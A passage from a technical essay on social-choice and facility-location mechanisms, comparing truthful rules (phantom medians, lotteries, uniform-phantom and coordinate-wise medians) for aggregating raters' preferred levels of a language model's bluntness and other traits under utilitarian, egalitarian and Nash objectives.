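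A developer can therefore use phantoms to build in a default. The phantoms also determine how many raters it takes to keep the model at or below a given level of bluntness. If j phantoms are at or below that level, k − j raters are enough. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) connect the phantoms with this winning-coalition description in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*. Spreading the phantoms evenly gives minorities a proportional say. For example, suppose the phantoms are at 3⅓ and 6⅔ on a scale from 0 to 10, two raters want 0, and one wants 10. The result is 3⅓, the same as the raters' mean. The ordinary median would be 0.

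### Why the midpoint invites exaggeration

For the egalitarian objective, only the lowest and highest ideal points matter. The best policy is the midpoint between them, which is 5 in the example and leaves nobody more than 5 away. But the rater at 10 can report 20, which moves the midpoint to 10. The rater at 0 can then report −20 and move it back to 0. If reports have no upper or lower limit, the two raters can keep exaggerating in response to each other indefinitely.

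If reports are limited to the range 0 to 10, they can settle, and we can compute how much lying increases the loss. With ideal points of 6 and 10, for example, the second rater can't report higher than 10, so the first reports 2 and gets a midpoint of exactly 6. The second rater is then 4 away, while the true midpoint, 8, would have left both 2 away. Lying never more than doubles the larger distance when there are two raters, because the equilibrium result is always between their ideal points.

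With more raters, some equilibria have no such limit. Suppose three raters all want 8 but report 0, 0 and 10. The midpoint is 5, and neither rater who reported 0 can raise it alone, because the other 0 still fixes the lower end. Raters would probably not make such foolish reports, but the price of anarchy is based on the worst equilibrium and is therefore infinite.

### Why 2 is the limit without chance

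Choosing the lowest report, the median report or a fixed dictator's ideal point is truthful and keeps the largest distance to any rater within twice the optimum. Each rule picks a point between the lowest and highest ideal points, so no rater is farther away than the full range, while the best possible point leaves the farthest rater half the range away. The median also minimises total distance, and the next argument shows that no deterministic truthful rule has a better egalitarian guarantee.

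Procaccia and Tennenholtz prove that no deterministic truthful rule can guarantee less than 2. The argument needs only two raters:

1. Suppose a truthful rule always has a ratio below 2. Give the raters ideal points 0 and 10, and call the rule's answer y. Assume y is at least 5, since the other case is a mirror image.
2. Now suppose the second rater's ideal point is y instead of 10. The best policy is y/2, with a largest distance of y/2.
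3. To have a ratio below 2, the rule must leave both raters less than y away, so it must return a point strictly between 0 and y. The second rater then has a positive cost.
4. If this rater reports 10, the reports are again 0 and 10 and the rule returns y, which is exactly what the rater wants. The rule is therefore not truthful, which contradicts the assumption.

With more than two raters, we can put all the others at 5 in both situations, and the same steps work. The limit is therefore 2 for any group of two or more raters. It holds even if the rule treats raters unequally or uses phantoms.

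### The left-right-middle lottery

Randomisation lowers the limit. Procaccia and Tennenholtz propose a lottery that returns the lowest report with probability 1/4, the highest with probability 1/4, and their midpoint with probability 1/2. If the reports span a range of 10, the worst-off rater is 10 from the result when the lottery picks an end and 5 from it when the lottery picks the midpoint. The expected largest distance is 7.5, which is 1.5 times the optimum of 5.

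Procaccia, Wajc and Zhang explain in *Approximation-Variance Tradeoffs in Facility Location Games* why including the midpoint doesn't bring back the reason to exaggerate. Suppose the rater at 10 reports 10 + δ. The upper end moves δ away from the rater, and the lottery picks it a quarter of the time. The midpoint moves δ/2 closer, and the lottery picks it half the time. The expected loss and gain are both δ/4, so they cancel. Once the midpoint has passed the rater's ideal point, exaggerating further increases the expected loss. Understating also increases it, because both the upper end and the midpoint move away from the rater.

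The lottery is also group strategyproof. The hardest case is when the lowest and highest raters both move their reports inwards. Every possible result still lies between their ideal points, so their expected distances from the result add up to the distance between those points, and one rater can gain only if the other loses.

Because the cancellation is exact, the rater at 10 in the example expects a distance of 5 for any report it gives between 10 and 20, so lying makes no difference to that rater. But a report of 20 would double the expected distance of the rater at 0, from 5 to 10. Strategyproofness allows this because it requires only that no rater can gain by lying.

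No truthful lottery has a worst-case ratio below 3/2 for the expected largest distance. The proof again starts with two raters, this time at 4 and 6. The policy's distances from 4 and 6 always add up to at least 2, so at least one rater must expect a distance of at least 1. We can suppose it is the rater at 6. We now move this rater's report to 8. The expected distance between the policy and 6 must still be at least 1, because otherwise a rater whose ideal is 6 would gain by reporting 8. The midpoint between the reports is now 6. If the policy is d away from the midpoint, the worst-off rater is 2 + d away from the policy, so the expected largest distance is at least 3. The optimum is 2, so the ratio is at least 3/2.

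Hastings and Ivkov (2026), in *Maximum-Cost Strategic Facility Location*, treat 2 and 3/2 as the settled values for a single trait. Their own results cover several traits at once, where most of this benefit from randomisation can disappear.

### Tossing a coin between the extremes

The egalitarian ratio of 3/2 is measured ex post, using the expected value of the largest distance. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026) found that the ratio falls to 1 when measured ex ante, using the largest of the expected distances.

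Their rule returns the lowest report, L, or the highest, R, with equal probability. A rater whose ideal point x lies between them is x − L from one and R − x from the other. These distances average (R − L)/2 for any x, so every rater's expected distance is half the range. No policy can make the largest expected distance smaller than that.

The rule is truthful because a rater gains nothing by misreporting. Any rater can push the lower end down or the upper end up, but this moves that end further from the rater's own ideal point. The lowest rater can also raise the lower end, but an honest report already puts it exactly where that rater wants it. The same reasoning applies to the highest rater and the upper end.

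For raters at 0, 2 and 10, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Expected distances | Total | Largest, ex ante | Largest, ex post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2, 0, 8 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Midpoint (not truthful) | 5, 3, 5 | 13 | 5 | 5 |
| Left-right-middle | 5, 4, 5 | 14 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Left-right coin | 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 5 | 10 |

The coin toss gives every rater an expected distance of 5. The left-right-middle lottery also reaches the ex ante optimum, and it gives the rater at 2 a smaller expected distance. Any lottery that is symmetric around the midpoint and never leaves the range reaches this optimum, because the two extreme raters each have an expected distance of half the range and nobody between them has a larger one. Procaccia and Tennenholtz's lottery was therefore already optimal ex ante, although they scored it ex post.

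The advantage of the coin toss is that it is truthful on every toss. "Return the lowest report" and "return the highest report" are each truthful, so a rater who knew how the coin would land still couldn't gain by lying. Under the left-right-middle lottery, a rater who knew that the midpoint was coming would exaggerate. Barak and Talgam-Cohen note that rules with this stronger truthfulness can't improve on the factor of 2 ex post by any constant amount. For these rules, the factor for the egalitarian objective is therefore 2 or 1, depending only on how we score the lottery.

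The coin toss's stronger truthfulness also protects against a wrong assumption about how raters feel. Suppose their loss is the square of the distance, so that one large miss is worse than two misses half the size. Under the left-right-middle lottery, the rater at 10 expects a loss of 37.5 from an honest report but only 33.3 from reporting 13⅓. Under the coin toss, honesty is still best. But the coin toss is no longer optimal, because the extreme raters each expect a squared loss of 50, compared with 25 at the midpoint.

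### What the coin toss does to total distance

Suppose k − 1 raters want 0 and one wants 10. The median is 0, which gives a total distance of 10. The coin toss returns 0 half the time, for the same total, and 10 the other half, for a total of 10(k − 1). Its expected total is therefore 5k, which is k/2 times the optimum. With 100 raters, the coin toss has an expected total of 500, compared with 10 for the median.

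The ratio can't get any worse than this. Every rater's expected distance is half the range, so the expected total is always k/2 times the range. The optimal total is at least the range, because the two extreme raters' distances alone add up to that much.

The midpoint, 5, also has a total distance of 5k in this example, so a developer who wanted to minimise the largest distance would have to accept the same total even if every rater were honest. Truthfulness and the coin therefore don't explain the whole loss.

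In another example, the coin toss itself causes the extra loss. Suppose 98 raters want 5, one wants 0 and one wants 10. A policy of 5 is best on both objectives, with a total distance of 10. The coin toss never returns 5, so its total is always 500. The left-right-middle lottery returns 5 half the time, so its expected total is 255.

A developer can also mix truthful rules, for instance using the coin toss with a small fixed probability and the median otherwise. The mixture stays truthful because the reports don't affect which rule is used. In the example with 99 raters at 0 and one at 10, using the coin toss 10% of the time lowers the lone rater's expected distance from 10 to 9.5 and raises the expected total distance from 10 to 59. A fixed policy of 0.5 gives the same two distances, so here too the loss comes from the conflict between the objectives. Barak and Talgam-Cohen list the trade-off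 between objectives as a direction for future work.

### Should a lottery be judged before or after the draw?

Ex ante scoring fits with truthfulness in expectation, and Barak and Talgam-Cohen also defend it as a kind of fairness. On this view, a rule is fair if it gives no one a worse prospect than necessary. If one rater is at 0 and another at 10, tossing a coin to choose between their positions is then as fair as a policy of 5, although the coin toss gets the worst ex post score possible within that range.

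The example with 98 raters at 5 is a good argument for the ex post objective. The coin toss gets a perfect ex ante score, even though it always returns a policy that almost nobody wants when nearly everyone wants 5. The ex ante score doesn't reflect this because it records only the largest expected distance, and the two extreme raters expect to be 5 away under either the coin toss or the policy at 5.

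Individual draws also matter because the designer may dislike risk, as Procaccia and colleagues point out. Each lottery they study picks with equal probability among four points, which are the two ends and two inner points equally far from the midpoint on either side. When the inner points meet at the midpoint, this is the left-right-middle lottery, and when they reach the ends, it is the left-right coin toss. As the inner points move outwards, the expected largest distance rises from 3/2 to 2 times the optimum, while its standard deviation falls from 1/2 of the optimum to 0.

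The two figures always add up to 2. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no truthful lottery can guarantee a smaller sum. A designer who weights standard deviation and expected loss equally therefore gains nothing from randomising, since returning the lowest report also guarantees 2.

As with the earlier coin toss between responses A and C, the ex post score suits a language model better if one draw permanently sets the model's behavior, and the ex ante score suits it better if the policy draws again for every prompt. Even with a new draw for every prompt, someone who asks the model one important medical question gets a single draw. Averaging over prompts also assumes that a very gentle answer followed by a very harsh one is as good as two moderate ones, which seems doubtful for bluntness.

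A developer who accepts ex ante scoring can still use the ex post score to break ties. The left-right-middle lottery and the coin toss are equally good ex ante, but the left-right-middle lottery scores better ex post. The coin toss is the safer choice if raters might predict the draw, or if the developer doubts that loss is linear.

### Protecting groups of raters

Developers may worry more about a group that the model serves badly than about the single unhappiest rater. In *Minimizing Inequity in Facility Location Games*, Guo and Zhou (2026) score each group by multiplying its weight by either the total distance of its members or the largest distance among them. The objective is to minimize the highest group score. The version with totals is the utilitarian objective when all raters belong to one group, and the egalitarian objective when each rater is a separate group and all weights are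 equal.

The proposed rule for group totals is the Balanced rule. At each point on the line, it counts the members of each group whose reports are at or below the point, multiplies each count by the group's weight, and takes the largest result. It does the same for members whose reports are above the point. The rule returns the lowest point at which the first number is at least as large as the second. With a single group this is the median, and with one equally weighted group per rater it is the lowest report.

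Suppose group A has four raters at 0 and group B has one rater at 10. With equal weights, the best policy is 2, where each group has a total distance of 8. The Balanced rule returns 0, where group B's total is 10, so the ratio is 1.25. If the developer instead weights each group by one over its size, so that the scores are average distances, the best policy is 5. The Balanced rule still returns 0, and the ratio is 2.

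The ratio never exceeds 2, whatever the groups and weights. Suppose the rule's point is a distance D below the best point. We can assume that no raters lie strictly between the two, because moving any such raters to the best point would only raise the ratio. Moving from the best point to the rule's point raises a group's score by at most D times its weighted number of members above the rule's point. By the rule's definition, some group has at least as large a weighted number of members at or below the rule's point. Those members are all at least D from the best point, so the best point's score is at least as large as the increase. The case where the rule's point is above the best point is similar.

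For the largest distance within each group, Guo and Zhou use the median of the heaviest group's reports and a set of phantoms, with one fewer phantom than the group has members. This Major-Phantom rule ignores all raters outside the heaviest group, which can be most of them, and still has a ratio of 2. If the heaviest group has only one member, there are no phantoms and that rater is a dictator.

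Neither version can have a guarantee below 2 for all groupings, because Procaccia and Tennenholtz's lower bound covers the case where each rater is a separate group. Earlier work had reached 2 for unweighted group totals and averages, and Guo and Zhou extend this to any weights and to raters who belong to several groups. Their rules don't use randomisation, which they leave for future work. They also assume that group membership is public, so raters can lie about their ideal points but not about their groups.

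### Why distances don't give a Nash score

Minimizing the product of the distances doesn't give a useful comparison, because the product is zero whenever the policy is at someone's ideal point. In the running example, 0, 2 and 10 would all be optimal, as would every dictatorship, and computing the ratio for any other point would require dividing by zero. Maximizing the product would be worse, since it rewards moving the model as far as possible from everybody.

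Nash welfare multiplies gains, so we would have to choose a distance B at which a rater gets nothing from a policy, and define the rater's utility as B minus the distance. For raters at 0, 2 and 10, the policy with the highest product of utilities is about 3.6 if B is 10, but 2, the median, if B is 20. The raters' ideal points don't determine which value of B is right. The other two objectives don't depend on B, because changing it doesn't move the policy with the smallest total distance or the one with the smallest maximum distance.

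## The same trait, with gain measured as satisfaction

We can include Nash welfare in the comparison once the scale has two fixed ends. Let bluntness run from 0 to 1, and let a rater with ideal point x get utility 1 − |y − x| from a policy at y. This sets B, the distance at which a rater's utility reaches 0, to the full width of the scale. Utilities can't be negative, and a rater gets 0 only if their ideal point is at one end and the policy is at the other.

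Suppose nine raters want 0 and one wants 1. A policy at y gives each of the nine a satisfaction of 1 − y and the lone rater a satisfaction of y.

| Policy | Utilities | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nine get 1, one gets 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | nine get 0.9, one gets 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | all get 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each policy in the table maximizes one objective. Average utility is 0.9 − 0.8y, so it is highest at y = 0. The lowest utility of any rater is the smaller of y and 1 − y, which is highest at y = 0.5. Nash welfare is the product of the raters' utilities. A small increase in y raises the lone rater's utility at a proportional rate of 1/y and lowers each of the other nine raters' utilities at a proportional rate of 1/(1 − y), so the product peaks where 1/y = 9/(1 − y), at y = 0.1. By the same calculation, whenever every rater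 is at 0 or 1, the Nash optimum equals the fraction of raters at 1.

This proportional influence can vanish when the two groups are closer together. A formula from Lam and colleagues for two groups implies that if the lone rater's ideal were 8/9 or less, the Nash optimum would be 0. The rule that returns the Nash optimum therefore rewards lying. A lone rater whose true ideal is 0.8 gets a satisfaction of 0.2 from an honest report, but reporting 1 moves the policy to 0.1 and raises that satisfaction to 0.3.

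The Nash optimum doesn't always lie between the median and the midpoint either. With three raters at 0, three at 0.5 and one at 1, both are 0.5, but Lam and colleagues find that the Nash optimum is about 0.446.

The ratios still depend on how we convert distance into utility. With utility 1 − |y − x|, the median maximises average utility, so its ratio is 1. Walsh (2020), in *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location at Limited Locations*, also considers a version that divides each rater's distance by the greatest distance that rater could face. A rater at 0.5 then gets 0 from a policy at either end, instead of 0.5. Walsh cites earlier results showing that the median has a utilitarian ratio of 3/2 in this version and that no deterministic truthful rule can get below about 1.07.

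### A rule that starts from the middle

The median does badly on the egalitarian and Nash objectives. In the example it returns 0, so the lone rater at 1 gets zero satisfaction, and both the minimum and the geometric mean are 0. A policy of 0.5 would have given everyone a satisfaction of 0.5, so both ratios are infinite. Two raters at 0 and one at 1 are enough to cause this.

Lam and colleagues study a truthful rule that avoids it, the median with all k − 1 phantoms at 1/2. This midpoint-or-nearest rule returns the report nearest to 1/2 if all the reports are on the same side of 1/2, and returns 1/2 otherwise. For example, reports of 0.6, 0.7 and 1 lead to a policy of 0.6.

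Its egalitarian ratio is 3/2. Let D be the distance from the policy to the farthest rater. D is never more than 1/2, because either the policy is 1/2 or all the raters are in the same half of the scale. The policy also lies between the lowest and highest ideal points, so these are at least D apart, and even the best policy leaves someone at least D/2 away. The ratio is therefore at most

(1 − D/2) / (1 − D),

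which rises with D and equals 3/2 when D = 1/2. Two raters at 1/2 and 1 reach this limit. The rule returns 1/2 and leaves one of them with 1/2, while a policy of 3/4 would give both of them 3/4.

No deterministic truthful rule can guarantee a ratio below 3/2. The proof adapts the two-rater argument for distances. Suppose the rule returns y, at least 1/2, for raters at 0 and 1. If the second rater's ideal point were y instead, the best policy would be y/2, which gives both raters 1 − y/2. A ratio below 3/2 requires giving the worst-off rater more than two-thirds of that, so the policy must be less than (1 + y)/3 away from 0. Because y is at least 1/2, (1 + y)/3 is at most y. The policy is therefore below the second rater's ideal point, and that rater would gain by reporting 1, which makes the rule return y. The same argument works with more raters if the others are all at 0.

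The best egalitarian ratio that a truthful deterministic rule can achieve is therefore 3/2 in satisfaction and 2 in distance. The two measures also rank the rules differently. The lowest report, the median and the midpoint-or-nearest point all have a ratio of 2 in distance, but in satisfaction the first two have infinite ratios and the third achieves the optimal 3/2.

The midpoint-or-nearest rule gives up some average utility to do this. In the example with nine raters at 0 and one at 1, it returns 0.5, which lowers the average from 0.9 to 0.5, a ratio of 1.8. Lam and colleagues prove that such a lopsided split is the worst case, with a ratio of 2 − 2/k for k raters. The true midpoint of the lowest and highest reports has the same worst-case utilitarian ratio, so, as with total distance, most of the loss comes from protecting the worst-off rater.

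### Product or geometric mean?

Whether a deterministic truthful rule can approximate Nash welfare within a constant factor depends on how Nash welfare is measured. Lam and colleagues use the raw product and prove that no such rule can. Walsh (2025), in *Equitable Mechanism Design for Facility Location*, uses the geometric mean and proves that the midpoint-or-nearest rule approximates it within a factor of 2.

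We can prove the negative result with a large group, half at 0 and half at 1/2. The best policy is 1/4. If the rule kept returning some other point as the group grew, each added pair of raters, one from each half, would multiply the raw ratio by the same number above 1. With enough pairs the ratio would pass any constant, so the rule must return a point very close to 1/4. Likewise, it must return a point very close to 1/2 when half the raters are at 0 and half are at 1. But then the raters at 1/2 in the first group would gain if they all reported 1. A truthful rule can't allow this, because they could change their reports one at a time, and no single change can bring the policy closer to 1/2.

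The midpoint-or-nearest rule gives every rater a satisfaction of at least 1/2, so the geometric mean is also at least 1/2. No policy can raise it above 1, so the ratio of the best geometric mean to the rule's is at most 2. The ratio approaches 2 as k grows when k − 1 raters are at 0 and one is at 1/2. The rule then returns 1/2, although returning 0 would give the last rater 1/2 and everyone else 1. In this case, the ratio of the products, before taking the kth root, is 2^(k−2), which Lam and colleagues show is the worst for three or more raters.

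| Raters | Raw-product ratio | Geometric-mean ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 256 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 3.2 × 10²⁹ | 1.97 |

Each row describes the same policy choice. The raw ratio is the geometric-mean ratio raised to the power k, so even a small loss per rater grows without limit as raters join. If the raw ratio stayed below a constant c for any number of raters, the geometric-mean ratio would stay below c^(1/k), which approaches 1 as k grows. Lam and colleagues' theorem therefore means that the loss per rater can't shrink to nothing as the group grows, and Walsh's theorem means that it need never reach a factor of 2.

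Walsh also proves a lower bound of 3/(2√2), or about 1.06, on the geometric-mean ratio of truthful rules that are efficient and treat raters alike. With two raters, such a rule is the median with one phantom at some point a, and we can assume that a is at most 1/2. If the raters are at a and 1, the rule returns a and their utilities are 1 and a. The halfway point would give both of them (1 + a)/2, so the ratio is

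(1 + a) / (2√a),

which is smallest when a = 1/2. Replacing each of the two raters with fifty identical ones leaves this bound at 1.06 but makes the raw-product ratio at least 361.

The geometric mean is the better index for comparing objectives, because it belongs to the same family of averages as the other two. Chan, Lin and Wang (2025), in *Obnoxious Facility Location Problems*, write this family as the power means,

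((u₁^p + u₂^p + … + u_k^p) / k)^(1/p).

The power mean with exponent p is the average when p = 1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0 and the minimum as p approaches −∞. If a rule halves everyone's utility, the ratio is 2 for every p, but it is 2^k for the raw product of k people's utilities. A developer can still use the raw product to choose a policy, because it ranks policies the same way as the geometric mean.

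### Lotteries lose their advantage

Measured by distance, the left-right-middle lottery has an ex post egalitarian ratio of 3/2, better than any deterministic truthful rule. Measured by satisfaction, it does worse than the deterministic midpoint-or-nearest rule, which guarantees 3/2. With raters at 0 and 1, the lottery picks one of the ends half the time, leaving someone with satisfaction 0, and the middle the other half, leaving everyone with 1/2. The expected minimum is 1/4, compared with 1/2 for a policy in the middle, so the lottery's ratio is 2.

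The lottery does even worse on Nash welfare, where Walsh gives its ratio as 4 for four or more raters. The worst case again has all but one rater at 0 and the last at 1. The expected geometric mean is 1/4, because choosing either end leaves somebody with zero satisfaction, while the optimum approaches 1 as the majority grows. The ratio for this split approaches 4 only in very large groups. With ten raters, it is about 2.9 (0.72/0.25).

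These scores are ex post, calculated after the lottery is drawn. Before the draw, each person's expected distance from the policy is at most half the range, so the lottery is still optimal under the egalitarian objective and its Nash ratio is at most 2. A developer who draws once and then keeps the model has reason to prefer the midpoint-or-nearest rule, because it never leaves anyone's satisfaction below 1/2.

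### When only some positions are allowed

So far a rule could return any point on the scale. A developer who has already trained two models, one very gentle and one very harsh, can choose only between 0 and 1. Walsh's 2020 paper shows that in such cases no deterministic truthful rule has a bounded egalitarian ratio.

The proof uses two raters with ideal points at 1/4 and 3/4. Suppose the rule returns 0. If the second rater's ideal point were 1, the rule would still have to return 0, because otherwise a rater at 3/4 would gain by reporting 1. With raters at 1/4 and 1, a policy of 0 gives the second rater zero satisfaction, while a policy of 1 would give the two raters 1/4 and 1 respectively. The ratio is therefore infinite, as is the Nash ratio. The case where the rule returns 1 is symmetric.

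The utilitarian ratio rises only from 1 to 3. Walsh shows that choosing the allowed position nearest to the median achieves a ratio of 3, and that no deterministic truthful rule does better. The egalitarian ratio also stays finite when measured in distance, rising from 2 to 3. The infinite ratio occurs because the rule gave a minimum satisfaction of zero when a small positive minimum was possible, a difference that barely affects a ratio of distances.

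Randomizing helps here, because tossing a fair coin between the two models and ignoring the reports gives every rater an expected satisfaction of exactly 1/2, wherever their ideal point is. No policy can give a rater an expected satisfaction above 1, so the ex ante ratio is at most 2 on all three objectives.

The same difficulty appears when raters want to avoid a point rather than be near one, for instance when each has a tone they can't stand. Chan and colleagues define a rater's utility as the distance from the disliked point, and they rely on an earlier proof that a deterministic truthful rule always picks from at most two fixed points. If each of those points has a rater who dislikes it, someone gets 0 whichever one the rule returns. The egalitarian and Nash ratios are therefore infinite, while the best utilitarian ratio is 3. With truthful lotteries, the best possible Nash ratio is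 between 1.10 and 2.41.

### Truthful stand-ins for the Nash policy

The Nash policy protects minorities in proportion to their size, but it rewards lying and can be awkward to compute. For example, with raters at 1/7, 2/7 and 6/7, the policy is (16 − √91)/21, or about 0.308. In *Strategyproof and Proportionally Fair Facility Location*, Aziz, Lam and colleagues (2021) look for truthful rules that offer similar protection.

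One modest guarantee is that every rater gets a utility of at least 1/k. Aziz and colleagues study truthful rules that treat raters alike and return any point on which all raters agree. They prove that such a rule gives this guarantee exactly when all its phantoms lie between 1/k and 1 − 1/k. The constrained median splits its phantoms as evenly as possible between those two points. In the nine-to-one example it returns 0.1 instead of 0, which lowers average utility from 0.9 to 0.82, a ratio of about 1.10. This is its worst ratio with ten raters, and its worst ratio approaches 1 as the group grows. No rule that guarantees each rater 1/k, truthful or not, can do better on the utilitarian objective.

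The same rule looks much worse when measured by total distance. If nine raters want 0 and one wants 0.1, the constrained median returns 0.1, which gives a total distance of 0.9. That is nine times the total distance from returning 0, although average utility falls only from 0.99 to 0.91.

Guaranteeing everyone 1/k is weak protection in a large group, however. The egalitarian proof for the midpoint-or-nearest rule extends to any rule whose phantoms lie between p and 1 − p. The farthest rater is then at most 1 − p away, and the egalitarian ratio is at most

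(1 + p) / (2p).

This is 3/2 when p = 1/2 but (k + 1)/2 when p = 1/k. The constrained median also does badly on Nash welfare if a large minority is far away. With fifty raters at 0.01 and fifty at 1, it returns 0.01, so the geometric mean is 0.1 instead of about 0.5.

A stronger requirement is that m raters who share an ideal point get at least m/k each. Aziz and colleagues prove that only one truthful rule meets it, which they call the Uniform Phantom mechanism. It takes the median of the k reports and k − 1 phantoms at 1/k, 2/k, …, (k − 1)/k. To see why it meets the requirement, suppose m raters share a point below the policy. The policy is the k-th lowest of the 2k − 1 reports and phantoms, so at most k − 1 of them lie below it. These include the m raters' reports, so at most k − 1 − m are phantoms. The policy is therefore at most (k − m)/k, so the m raters are at most 1 − m/k away from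 it and get at least m/k each.

When every rater is at 0 or 1, the uniform-phantom rule returns the fraction of raters at 1, which is the Nash optimum. In other cases the two can differ. Aziz and colleagues compare the welfare each rule produces for six raters, with four at 0, one at 0.8 and one at 1.

| Rule | Policy | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
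| Constrained median | 0.167 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.556 |
| Nash optimum (not truthful) | 0.284 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.575 |
| Uniform phantom | 0.333 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.572 |
| Midpoint (not truthful) | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.529 |

The uniform-phantom rule loses less than 1% of the best Nash welfare here. Its worst case isn't much worse. Suppose the rule returns y and the Nash optimum, z, is higher. Because the phantoms are evenly spaced, at most a fraction y of the raters can have ideal points above y. Moving to z multiplies the utility of any of these raters by at most z/y. It multiplies the utility of every other rater by at most 1 − (z − y). The geometric-mean ratio is therefore at most

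(z/y)^y × (1 − z + y)^(1−y).

This has a maximum of about 1.16, when y is about 0.73 and z is 1. The limit is reachable, for example with 73 raters at 1 and 27 at 0.73. The case where the Nash optimum is lower is a mirror image.

The uniform-phantom rule closes most of the gap Walsh left between the lower bound of 1.06 and the midpoint-or-nearest rule's upper bound of 2. Truthfulness therefore sacrifices little Nash welfare, as long as we measure that welfare by the geometric mean and the raters' utilities fall linearly with distance.

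Under this rule, the utilitarian ratio approaches (√2 + 1)/2, or about 1.207, and is largest when about 29% of the raters are at one end and the rest at the other. Aziz and colleagues show that no rule with the m/k guarantee can do better, whether it is truthful or not. The egalitarian ratio is (k + 1)/2, compared with k/2 for the Nash optimum. On both objectives, nearly all of the loss comes from aiming for proportional influence, and requiring honesty adds very little.

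The uniform-phantom rule can also be compared directly with averaging the reports, which raters can manipulate. With raters at 0, 0.2 and 1, the mean is 0.4. The middle rater would prefer a lower result and reports 0, which brings the mean to 1/3. Nobody can then improve their own outcome, and 1/3 is also what the uniform-phantom rule returns for honest reports. Aziz and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of averaging leads to the uniform-phantom policy, so the price of anarchy of averaging equals the truthful rule's ratio on every objective. Under the truthful rule, raters don't have to work out how far to exaggerate, but the policy is no better than the one averaging reaches in equilibrium.

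*Random Rank* (Aziz, Lam and colleagues, 2022) sets an even stricter standard, requiring that when raters form two groups at different points, both groups have the same total distance from the policy. No deterministic truthful rule satisfies this, but a lottery satisfies it on average if it picks a rank from 1 to k at random and returns the report at that rank. This gives the same odds as random dictatorship. In the nine-to-one example, expected satisfaction is 0.9 for each of the nine raters and 0.1 for the lone rater, just as under a fixed policy of 0.1. But every draw leaves someone with no satisfaction, so the Nash score after the draw is 0, compared with 0.72 under the fixed policy.

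The worst-case loss of satisfaction from proportionality grows with the number of options. Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation*, study how to divide a budget among m options, which could represent the share of a model's answers written in each of m tones. With two options, this is the same problem as choosing a point between 0 and 1. They require only that, when every person wants the whole budget spent on a single option, each option's share match the fraction of people who want it. The lowest possible utilitarian ratio is then (√m + 1)/2, which is 1.207 for two options and 2 for nine. A truthful rule achieves this ratio, so requiring truthfulness again does not make the worst case any worse.

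### Worst-case ratios on a bounded scale

The table covers groups of k raters, where k is at least 3. Nash ratios use the geometric mean, and the lottery's scores are ex post. "Up to" marks a limit over groups of any size.

| Rule | Truthful | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Yes | 1 | ∞ | ∞ |
| Midpoint-or-nearest | Yes | 2 − 2/k | 3/2 | 2^(1−2/k), up to 2 |
| Constrained median | Yes | 1 + (k − 2)/(k² − 2k + 2) | (k + 1)/2 | about √k/2 in large groups |
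| Uniform phantom | Yes | up to 1.21 | (k + 1)/2 | up to 1.16 |
| Left-right-middle lottery | Yes, in expectation | 2 − 2/k | 2 | up to 4 |
| Midpoint | No | 2 − 2/k | 1 | up to 2 |
| Nash optimum | No | between 1.21 and 2 in large groups | k/2 | 1 |
| Best deterministic truthful guarantee | Yes | 1 | 3/2 | between 1.06 and 1.16 (efficient rules that treat raters alike) |

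## Several disputed traits at once

Raters may disagree about length and many other traits as well as bluntness. If we treat each trait as an axis, each rater's ideal policy is a point in a space of d dimensions, where d is the number of traits. A rater's loss is still the straight-line distance from their ideal point to the policy. For example, a policy that is 3 steps off in bluntness and 4 in length gives a loss of 5.

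With one trait, the median is truthful and minimises total distance, which is the utilitarian objective. With two traits, no truthful rule that treats raters alike can minimise total distance, so requiring truthfulness can lead to a worse result even under that objective.

### One median per trait

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the raters' ideal points, and raters can manipulate it by misreporting. Suppose four raters have ideal points (0, 0), (0, 4), (−2, 1) and (2, 3). Their geometric median is (0, 2), where the diagonals of the quadrilateral cross, because the distances from any point to two opposite corners can't add up to less than the diagonal between them. If the rater at (2, 3) reports (2, 5), the crossing moves to (0, 3), and its distance from that rater's true ideal point falls from 2.24 to 2.

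The coordinate-wise median takes the median bluntness and the median length separately. On each axis, a lie either leaves the median unchanged or moves it further from the rater's own value. A lie therefore can't reduce the straight-line distance between the outcome and the rater's own position, so the rule is truthful.

Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location*, measure what this rule loses. Suppose three raters are at (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 1). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0), with a total distance of 5. The geometric median is (0, 1), with a total of 2√5, or about 4.47. The ratio of 1.118 is the worst possible for three raters. For any odd number k, the worst ratio is

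√2 × √(k² + 1) / (k + 1),

which is 1.20 for five raters and approaches √2, or about 1.414, in large groups.

A large group shows where the √2 comes from. Suppose half the raters are at (1, 0), half are at (0, 1), and one extra rater is at (0, 0). The extra rater decides both medians, so the rule returns (0, 0), which is 1 away from everyone else. The point (½, ½) would be about 0.71 away from them. The loss can't exceed this factor of √2, because the coordinate-wise median minimises the sum of all the raters' bluntness and length gaps. For each rater, the two gaps add up to at least the straight-line distance and at most √2 times it.

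Goel and Hann-Caruthers also prove that no other deterministic truthful rule that treats raters alike does better. Any such rule either is a coordinate-wise median with phantoms or sometimes ignores a unanimous wish, which makes its ratio infinite. Phantoms don't help in the worst case, because they stay fixed while we can shift or reflect the raters' ideal points until the rule does badly. A fixed dictator, which doesn't treat raters alike, does much worse, with a ratio of k − 1 when everyone else shares a different ideal point.

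### Rotating the axes at random

In the example with two large groups, the loss depends on which traits the developer chose to measure. If the axes were "bluntness plus length" and "length minus bluntness", taking the median on each axis would give (½, ½), which is almost optimal. But every fixed pair of axes has an equally bad example. Choosing the axes after seeing the reports could give raters a new reason to lie.

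Barak (2026), in *Facility Location Mechanism Design*, solves this by choosing the angle of the axes at random, taking the median along each axis, and converting the result back to the original traits. The rule is truthful for every angle, so a rater can't gain by lying even if they know the angle in advance. For two traits, the rule's worst-case utilitarian ratio is exactly 4/π, or about 1.273.

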